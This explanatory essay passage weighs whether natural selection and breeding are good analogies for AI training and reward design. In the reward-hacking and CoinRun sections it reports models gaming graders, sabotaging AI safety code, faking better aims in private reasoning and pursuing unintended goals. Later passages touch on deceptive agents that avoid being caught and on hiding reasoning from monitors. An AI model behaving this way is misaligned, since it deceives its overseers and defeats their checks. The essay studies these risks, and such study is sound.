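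A more direct reply to Pope is that the two levels don't matter. Even if selection had acted directly on behaviour, with no learning in between, many different goals would have produced the same behaviour in the ancestral environment, so selection could not have favoured one over another. This reply is sound, but it repeats the point about red doors, which can be made without evolution. It doesn't settle which of the matching goals a given algorithm tends to find, and the differences between genes and parameters could matter a great deal there.

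Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the differences between training and natural selection are large. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online material for their book, notes that natural selection had to fit everything it learned into about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes, at a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters on every batch of text. They argue that this difference is a reason for more pessimism, because the genome had so little room that the simplest way to make an early human look like a good friend was to make a real one, while a large network has room for countless patterns of friendly conversation and can produce them without being a friend.

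This is a reply to people who expect AI systems to acquire kindness as humans did. But it also makes human evolution a weaker basis for forecasting, because differences large enough to stop kindness from carrying over may also stop the failure from carrying over. The supplement itself recommends using biological analogies with care.

Reinforcement learning is also closer to natural selection than text prediction is in how much information it learns from. In text prediction, every word supplies a correct answer. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit for a whole attempt, however long, and doesn't show what the model should have done instead. But training makes up for this with a huge number of attempts, and gradient descent uses each result to adjust every parameter, which selection can't do.

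### Why human abilities rose so quickly

In a second essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) answers the argument about timing by attributing the burst in human abilities to culture. When an animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost. If a brain updates twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that selection takes one step. Once people could pass on what they had learned, passing on even 1 part in 10,000 of it would have let culture accumulate information roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes did.

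The 100,000 figure is only an illustration, since it assumes that a brain update is worth as much as an evolutionary one and relies on a guess of 1 in 10,000. The mechanism is plausible without it. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model and keep its parameters, rather than training billions of learners, deleting them all and keeping only a slight change to the training code. A new model therefore has no similar store of wasted learning to use.

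Pope still thinks AI abilities could rise fast, for example if AI systems speed up AI research, but he expects developers to be able to test such changes on current systems as they go. His account removes one reason to expect sudden failure, but others remain. Developers could also fail to correct a model in time if it learned quickly while in use or behaved differently when it knew it was being trained, and neither would require anything like human culture.

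### Breeding instead of natural selection

Another objection is to the first premise. "Fitness" is a name for whatever selection favours, which changes with the environment. *The Standard Analogy* gives the example of a dairy farmer. One could say that he breeds cows for fitness, because the cows that give more milk leave more calves, but it is more informative to say that he breeds them for milk. In the same sense, selection shaped people to find food, make allies, avoid disease and have sex, and they still try to do all of these things.

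*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares training to dog breeding. A breeder, like an AI developer, chooses both the conditions and the traits to reward. Dogs have become friendlier to people over about ten thousand years, and most breeds that often attack people were bred for aggression.

The essay acknowledges that the example of dogs has limits. It describes a scenario in which superintelligent dogs replace humanity with better owners, and notes that a dog's genome contains no concept of an ideal companion, whereas a language model can describe one in detail.

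Breeders also get unpleasant surprises, and the pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* mentions two. Researchers who selected insects for small populations got insects that ate larvae instead of breeding less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop produced aggressive birds that made their neighbours lay fewer. The optimist answers that a careful breeder could have foreseen these results, and that AI developers can supply far more detailed feedback than a breeder can.

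Pope gives a similar answer about ice cream, according to a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Selection couldn't penalise a taste for ice cream because ice cream didn't exist while humans were evolving, but developers can penalise behaviour they don't want. They can do so only if they can produce that behaviour in training and recognise it. *AGI Ruin* argues that some situations are too dangerous to rehearse, such as a real opportunity to overpower the developers. The two sides therefore disagree less about evolution than about how well training on safe cases prepares a system for dangerous ones, which animal examples can't settle.

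### Whether humans are a failure

The second premise has critics too. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell (2023) argues that the proper test is how many copies of their genes humans have made. He estimates that, by that measure, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. He thinks it is irrelevant that few people consciously aim at fitness, since a brain built to do so might have done worse. He would also expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing.

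Critics of the essay reply that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, whether or not the population grows. Suppose half of 100 animals carry a gene that helps them at everyone else's expense, so that carriers leave one surviving offspring each and the others leave 0.8. The next generation has 50 carriers and 40 others, so the gene's share rises from 50% to 56% even though the population shrinks. By this standard, people who could support large families but choose small ones are failing. Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups, and that a gene that ruined its species would disappear with it.

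They also disagree about the future. If people replace DNA with something else, the number of human genes could fall to zero. Cannell regards this as speculation, and it would be circular to count a predicted disaster as evidence that disasters happen. But the past record is also limited, because people could not discuss it if their own species had died out.

Cannell's figures count against the claim that humans are an example of a catastrophic failure that has already happened. They don't show that training will go well, since measuring the same history differently leads to a different conclusion. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, dynomight suggests asking separately how well evolution broke reproduction down into simpler goals and how well it got people to pursue those goals. Judging by people who use contraception while enjoying sex, evolution seems to have done the second well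 and the first badly.

### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Alex Turner accepts the weak claim and rejects the gloomy conclusion. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward is best understood as something that changes a system, which need not become something the system seeks. A simple training rule shows how:

θ ← θ + αR ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and θ and α are the policy's parameters and the step size, as before. The reward R only sets how strongly the update makes that action more or less likely. The policy doesn't have to receive R as an input or represent it.

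Training strengthens behavior based on what the program actually did. Suppose a bug in Pac-Man would add 1,000 points after an odd sequence of moves. The policy with the highest return would exploit the bug. But if the program never happens to make those moves, it never gets the points, so training doesn't make the moves more likely.

Some learners do aim at reward, however. The worm-eating bird in Sorg and colleagues' experiments was designed to plan the moves that would bring the most reward. Turner's argument fits best where training adjusts a policy without such planning. Even there, it shows only that a system need not seek reward. A language model with information about how developers train models, for example, could learn to reason about its grader. Claude Mythos Preview's habit of writing notes to an imaginary reviewer may be a small step in that direction, or may just be a habit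 that training rewarded.

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* states the problem without evolution. It predicts that training will favour a pattern of thought to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected, and it allows for some patterns being more likely from the start. A model that wants to help the user, one that wants reward and one that has merely picked up useful habits might all earn the same reward. The result then depends on which pattern was more likely to begin with, and finding that out requires experiments.

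### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a test much like the one with the red doors. It used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies. The agent earned its reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training.

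The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ran to the end of the level and often passed a coin they could easily have collected. Their skills carried over to the new levels, but the aim their designers intended did not. When the researchers placed the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often.

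In another of their games, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every one helped. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. This resembles a taste for sugar that persists when food is plentiful, but here researchers could inspect the whole training process.

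These results support the weak claim more directly than human history does, because the agents were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. They are poor evidence for the strong claim, because the researchers deliberately built games in which two aims were indistinguishable during training, and a small change to the levels removed much of the problem. The agents may also have been too simple to understand what the coin was for. "Run right" may describe a habit rather than a goal, and a model that understood the task might generalise differently.

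### Reward hacking in a language model

A later experiment used a model that could understand the task. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* in November 2025. They started with a language model that had learned to predict text, and taught it about ways to cheat graders through either extra training documents or its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming environments from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

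The model learned to get passing grades without doing the work, as the researchers expected. Other kinds of bad behaviour, which the training had not rewarded, became more common at about the point when it learned to cheat. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning showed that it was pretending to have better aims than it had.

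Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on tasks where it took actions on a computer. Changing the prompt during the original training worked better. The researchers added a line that presented cheating as acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

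The reward function was the same with and without the line permitting the model to cheat, and the model learned to cheat either way. But the line changed how the cheating spread to the rest of its behaviour. The researchers' explanation is that the model had learned from its training text to associate cheating with other kinds of wrongdoing, and that permission to cheat broke the association. If so, the outcome depended on the model's training text, which has no close counterpart in natural selection.

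The experiment therefore supports the weak claim and goes somewhat further by showing that reinforcement learning in a company's own environments can produce harmful behaviour that no grader rewarded. It also fits Turner's view that a reward's effect depends on what it strengthens. But the graders were faulty, so the experiment can't show what a well-designed reward would have done. The researchers had also made cheating more likely by describing it beforehand. One line of instructions removed most of the damage, so that reward did not make harmful aims inevitable.

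In its 2026 account of its security incidents, Anthropic says it suspects that hackable training environments contributed to them, which gives some reason to think the finding matters in practice. This is only a suspicion about a few models from one company, so it can't establish the probability that the strong claim requires. But it comes from the kind of training at issue, whereas evidence from human evolution does not.

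## Do designers play the part of natural selection?

The other evolutionary comparison is between natural selection and the people who design the training. Byrnes set it out in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* as part of a forecast about how people would build AGI. He had no view on which approach would be safer and expected serious problems controlling the result either way.

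### What Byrnes rejected and what he predicted

Byrnes argued against a forecast that combines three claims:

- People will write a learning algorithm that automatically searches for another algorithm, much as evolution found the human brain.
- The search will do most of the design work, so nobody will understand how its product works or how it learns.
- That product will be the AGI by itself. A person can answer a hard question without waiting for evolution to supply cleverer descendants, and the AGI won't need more training to answer one either.

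He doubted that all three would hold at once, but thought two might. For example, a search might tune the learning rate of an algorithm that people had written, or a system might have to keep learning while in use, as people do.

He instead compares the genome to the code for training and running a program, and divides the brain into a learning algorithm, mainly in the neocortex, and a separate system that calculates rewards. He expected engineers to develop something like the learning algorithm but mostly ignore the brain's rewards, since a machine has no heart rate to regulate and no need to fear spiders. They would write their own reward function, "starting with whatever is easy and obvious", and adjust it by trial and error.

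Byrnes calls this "intelligent design, not evolution", since engineers don't work the way natural selection does.

### Why people and not a search

One of Byrnes's reasons is that engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics, built prototypes and tested them. They didn't breed generations of machines and keep the ones that flew best. A commenter objected that machine learning already relies on automated search far more than other kinds of engineering do, and Byrnes conceded that such comparisons have limits.

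His other reasons are that learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles and that testing one can occupy a large computer for weeks. Automated search suits algorithms that need little computation and are too complicated for people to write, such as the rules for recognising a truck in a photograph.

Suppose each candidate takes a month to train and the only result is whether it passed. Testing one candidate at a time for ten years would give at most 120 bits of information. Testing 100 at a time would raise that limit to 12,000 bits, or about 1.5 kilobytes, which is very little to design a learning algorithm with. Byrnes estimates that training AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, used many gigabytes of information.

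This argument is much weaker for reward functions, because they can be tiny. Choosing one of nine values for each of the four numbers in the Hungry-Thirsty reward function takes about 13 bits. A search that could never design a learning algorithm from scratch might therefore still find a good reward function, and several searches have.

Byrnes also expected an algorithm found by search to run slowly. A neural network mostly multiplies matrices, so it would sort a list far less efficiently than ordinary sorting code. He had no measurements, but thought the slowdown could reach several orders of magnitude. A commenter, also without measurements, expected a slowdown of much less than a factor of ten if people chose a network suited to their hardware.

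### Automated discovery, and how the forecast has fared

The sharpest objection in the comments was that programs had already discovered learning algorithms. For example, a search by Co-Reyes and colleagues had arrived at temporal-difference learning. Byrnes replied that the search had supplied only one formula, which he estimated at 104 bits at most, alongside what would probably be thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also designed the search space so that it could express existing algorithms.

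That reply is less convincing now. Byrnes wrote in 2021 that, as far as he knew, no automated search for new learning principles had produced state-of-the-art results. Oh and colleagues' search has since done so, and the learning rule it found is a neural network, which is harder to read than a formula. But people still built the agents and chose the environments for the search.

Byrnes's forecast about rewards has held up better. Nearly all the practitioners in Booth's survey had used trial and error to design rewards, and companies revise graders after seeing what their models do. Programs and language models now do some of this work, but people still decide what counts as success. Byrnes deserves only modest credit, however, because trial and error was already common in 2021.

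The claim that a finished model could be an AGI by itself also looks more plausible than it did then. Byrnes argued that nobody could learn linear algebra without changing the connections in their brain, and that a model like GPT-3 would likewise need to update its parameters to build up new knowledge. Commenters answered that GPT-3 could already use what it had just read, and that a model could write what it learned to an external memory. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 can now work through long problems without updating their parameters.

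Byrnes's forecast was about AGI, so none of this shows whether it is right. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he says that language models don't yet meet his definition of AGI, and that he expects researchers to return to agents that learn mainly by reinforcement.

### A designer called Ev

Byrnes later turned the designer analogy into a thought experiment. A demigod called Ev designs humans on the African savannah 100,000 years ago, aiming to give them high inclusive genetic fitness. Ev gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a reward function of innate drives. Injuries hurt, so people learn to avoid them. Sweet food is rewarding, especially when they are hungry. Ev tests her humans on the savannah, adjusts the settings, and then leaves them alone.

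Byrnes thinks Ev would be surprised by the results. People avoid walking under ladders and care about the position of Jupiter. They invented ice cream and cola, and they satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Some take drugs to change the appetite or attention she gave them. In the analogy, Ev represents AI developers, a human lifetime represents a training run, and her departure represents the point when AI systems act without detailed human approval.

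The surprises can arise because a reward differs from the designer's aim, or because what the learner ends up wanting differs from the reward. Byrnes gives an example of the second in *Reward Function Design* (2025), a companion to his call for a new field. Many people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would be rewarding. Some people with an alcohol addiction even take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and so bring the reward into line with what they want.

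Here are two human cases beside two from the game experiments:

| Behaviour | Serves the designer's aim? | Would earn reward? | Does the learner do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeating ice cream | No | Yes | Often |
| Taking an addictive drug | No | Yes | Often not |
| Circling the lagoon in CoastRunners | No | Yes | Yes |
| Running past the coin in CoinRun | No | No | Yes |

In the ice cream and lagoon examples, the reward differs from the aim. In CoinRun, the designers were happy with the reward, but the agent learned to pursue something else. These two gaps partly cancel in the drug example, because people who avoid the drug, even though it would be rewarding, do what Ev would have wanted. A designer can't count on this, and Byrnes points out that an agent that edits its own rewards is hard to predict.

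The thought experiment avoids Pope's objection that selection shaped genes and not values, because Ev is surprised even though she never shapes anyone's values directly. But Byrnes already knew how human history had turned out when he invented her, so the story can't show how likely such surprises are. By Cannell's measure, the number of gene copies, she might even be delighted. Ev also never goes back to fix a drive, whereas AI developers can revise a reward as long as they can see what is going wrong and still control the system.

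### The comparison point by point

The table below compares natural selection with the people and programs that choose rewards. Several of the biological entries come from Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*.

| Question | People revising a reward | Programs searching for one | Natural selection | Source for the biology |
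|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criterion? | Designers, sometimes using a game's score or users' ratings | People, in nearly every case | Nobody; organisms survive long enough to reproduce or they don't | Hamidi and Deacon |
| How many outer rounds? | About four rewards in an hour in one study; large projects publish no full count | From 40 trained policies in BIRD to 1,000 in the robot searches | One per generation, over millions of generations | Pope for the rate; a comment on Byrnes's essay for the number |
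| What information do they use? | Videos, plots, ratings and written reasoning | A score, sometimes with training statistics or comments | Differences in survival and reproduction, with no error signal | Hamidi and Deacon |
| Is there foresight? | Some, though it is often wrong | None in evolutionary search; language models can reason about the task | None | Hamidi and Deacon |
| Does the reward change during a run? | Sometimes, as with OpenAI Five | In capture the flag and gradient methods, but not in Eureka | No; inherited rewards change over generations | *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* |
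| Can the designer inspect the learner? | Partly | Usually only its behaviour or score | No, but innate circuits may respond to what a brain has learned | *Reward Function Design* |

The biological entry on changing rewards may have an exception. Hamidi and Deacon discuss theories in which patterns of brain activity copy themselves, vary and compete within a single lifetime. They suggest that these patterns could represent reward functions, so a brain might select some of its own rewards. They acknowledge that these mechanisms are hypothetical.

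Natural selection also lacks a fixed target. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* gives the example of side-blotched lizards, whose most common throat colour changes in a repeating cycle. Each colour goes with a different mating strategy, and a strategy's success depends on which others are common. Designers change their targets too, as OpenAI did when it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But they can do so because they have learned something about what they want.

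A reply to that essay points out that any two things differ, and that a difference matters only if it undermines the point of the comparison. The designer analogy can support several points, some better than others.

The best-supported claim is that an outer loop can favour a reward that differs from the criterion it uses to select rewards. The loop only has to keep or discard rewards according to their results, which people, programs and natural selection all do. In Hungry-Thirsty, such a loop produced a reward that penalised thirst, although the fitness measure ignored thirst.

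The analogy gives much less reason to expect a reward to be well tuned. Hunger and pain have been tested over millions of generations, while the participants in Booth's study had an hour. Foresight could make up for having few rounds of testing, but more than half of the participants still submitted a reward that failed to encode the task.

People have the clearest advantage over natural selection when circumstances change, because a developer who notices a problem can change a grader between runs or during one. But people miss some problems, as Anthropic's reviewers did when they dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments.

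Developers can also reward things that genes can't easily specify. Byrnes contrasts the small genome with the more than 100 trillion synapses in the neocortex, though he later accepted that the number of synapses doesn't directly measure stored information. The neuroscientist Zador calls the genome's limited capacity to specify the brain's wiring a "genomic bottleneck". Genes can build a detector for sweetness, but a company that wants to reward honesty doesn't have to express it as a sensation such as taste or pain. It can write a paragraph about honesty and have a language model grade answers against it, though the model may misapply the paragraph.

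### The technology economy as the selector

In an exchange with Byrnes, Cannell compares genetic evolution to the evolution of technology and ideas, rather than to the work of any one designer. He compares lifetime learning to the training of a model. A commenter on Byrnes's essay had similarly suggested that code libraries evolve as better ones displace others in the market, in competition for academic prestige and in researchers' minds.

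This mapping fits one row of the table better than the designer analogy does, because nobody sets a criterion for the whole industry, while a designer sets her own. Under this mapping, the designer is a source of variation rather than the selector, although she makes changes on purpose and genetic mutations are random.

Reward functions pass from one project to another. Many practitioners in Booth's survey had started from someone else's reward function, and some Atari researchers still clip rewards as others did in 2013. Vendors may also sell the same training environment to several developers, since exclusive rights cost extra.

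There is less evidence that the market decides which rewards spread. The sycophantic GPT-4o update suggests that popularity with users can help keep a bad reward in use, though in that case only for a few days. Testing the idea would require records of which rewards companies copied or dropped, and whether sales influenced those decisions. Without such records, almost any reward still in use could count as a success of selection, so the analogy predicts very little.

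Cannell and Byrnes also disagree about whether natural selection is a form of reinforcement learning. Cannell says it isn't, because a reward function is a stand-in for a more complicated aim and natural selection has no stand-in. Byrnes answers that a reward need not be a stand-in, since AlphaZero's reward for winning was exactly what its designers wanted. They agree on the more important point that lifetime learning resembles AI training much more closely than natural selection does.

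### What counts as reward in a person

The designer analogy assumes that innate drives are the human reward function, which philosophers dispute. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) starts from two roles that reward has in standard reinforcement learning, as the signal that updates the learner's estimates and as what the learner tries to maximise.

He illustrates the updating job with temporal-difference learning. Leaving out the discount factor and the learning rate, the error is

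δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

where V(s) is the value the learner expects from state s, s′ is the next state and r is the reward. Suppose a mouse hears a sound it has no expectations about, and then gets cheese worth a reward of 1. If it expects nothing further, δ is 1, and the estimated value of the sound rises by 1.

The nativist view, as de Font-Reaulx calls it, is that reward in people is the innate signal triggered by things like food, sex and injury. This fits reward's role in learning, but it implies that people value science or love only as a means to such signals, and that the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces them. The goal-based view is that reward is the achievement of whatever people want for its own sake, such as their children's happiness. But people learn many of these goals, and the learning that produces them needs some other target.

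His alternative is to separate the two jobs. Innate signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and the mind tries to maximise that quantity. In the same way, light on the retina is evidence of how far away an object is, rather than the distance itself. A person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, although the taste hasn't changed.

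The signal can be noisy and still teach the right values, as long as its errors average out. But if it overrates sweet food by 0.5 every time, the learner's estimate will end up 0.5 too high, however much the learner eats. De Font-Reaulx gives nearly the same example, with healthy eating as the true target and sugar as the signal. On this view, Ev gave people biased evidence about ice cream, and they can sometimes correct for the bias by thinking.

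What the designer analogy implies about people depends on which of these views is right. On the nativist view, natural selection produced the whole human reward function. On the goal-based view, each person acquires part of it during life, so selection is at most one of the designers. On de Font-Reaulx's view, selection supplied the signals, but people don't ultimately pursue them.

Byrnes avoids the dispute by defining the reward function as whatever fills the reward slot in a learning algorithm. In the comments on *Reward Function Design*, he argues that whether the trained agent knows or cares about its reward function is a separate question that depends on the algorithm. This definition is enough for comparing drives with code, but it doesn't explain what people want.

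De Font-Reaulx thinks his account also matters for AI safety. An agent that treated reward as evidence would have no reason to tamper with the signal, because tampering would only mislead it. That would be useful, but standard temporal-difference learning uses the reward as both the evidence and the target, so developers would have to build agents differently to get this property.

### A field of reward function design

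Byrnes wants researchers to study reward functions as a subject in their own right. A reward function is a tiny part of a program's code but hugely affects what the program does. If AlphaZero's developers had rewarded losing instead of winning, the same algorithm would have become extremely good at losing. Like Knox and colleagues, Byrnes complains that textbooks hardly cover how to design reward functions. He says neuroscientists interested in AI also concentrate on how the brain learns and neglect the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply most of its rewards. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay by a neuroscientist, argues that researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have barely explored training signals.

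Byrnes is most concerned about deception. A developer may intend to penalise lying, but a reward that depends only on visible behaviour can penalise only the lies that someone catches. He argues that a capable agent would learn to avoid getting caught.

He thinks human social instincts may suggest a solution, since many people treat others decently even when nobody is watching. In *Social drives 1*, he argues that working out how these instincts operate could explain human morality and help with controlling AGI. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* requires such an explanation to read like simple computer code and to fit everyday behaviour, evolution and what neurons can do.

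Spiders provide a simple example of Byrnes's hypothesis. Genes can build a circuit that produces an unpleasant feeling when a person sees a spider, but not one that directly detects a spider hidden behind the sofa. If the feeling depended only on seeing the spider, a person could stop it by closing their eyes. Byrnes suggests that part of the brain learns which thoughts go with real spiders, and then triggers the same feeling when those thoughts occur.

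Compassion might work in a similar way. A circuit learns to recognise other people from their faces and voices while they are present. When they are absent, it stops learning but still responds, so the thought of an absent friend in pain is unpleasant too. The reward then depends on what a person thinks as well as what they do, so it can discourage cruelty even if nobody else notices it.

Copying this in a machine could be risky, because a reward based on a model's internal activity could teach the model to disguise that activity. OpenAI and Anthropic try to keep graders away from a model's chain of thought for the same reason. Pausing the detector's learning, as Byrnes supposes the brain does, might not prevent this, since the rest of the model would keep learning.

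The account of human instincts is also unfinished. A reader of *Social drives 1* questioned its division of people into friends and enemies. A close friend's success can feel threatening, and people can admire a rival or pity a wounded enemy soldier.

Other critics doubt that the reward function matters so much. Byrnes contrasts a person, who can learn to drive in about a week, with self-driving cars, which took dozens of experts 15 years and $5 billion. Commenters replied that a new driver already has years of experience of the world, and that engineers have spent more than a century adapting roads and cars to people. They thought these advantages explained much more of the difference than better rewards did.

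Another commenter agreed with the call but wanted it to cover language models, whose rewards often come from a written specification that another model interprets. The commenter wrote that developers use such rewards widely but seldom compare how different ones would change a model's behaviour.

One commenter proposed letting a program search for suitable rewards in simulated societies of agents. Byrnes replied that researchers first need a range of candidate rewards that includes some good ones, and he thinks finding that range will take new theory. He accepted that trial and error might then be necessary to set the strength of each drive, because extreme settings seem to cause serious problems in people. But he warned that a reward that works in a simulation could fail outside it. For example, an AI might be compassionate towards other AIs but indifferent to humans.
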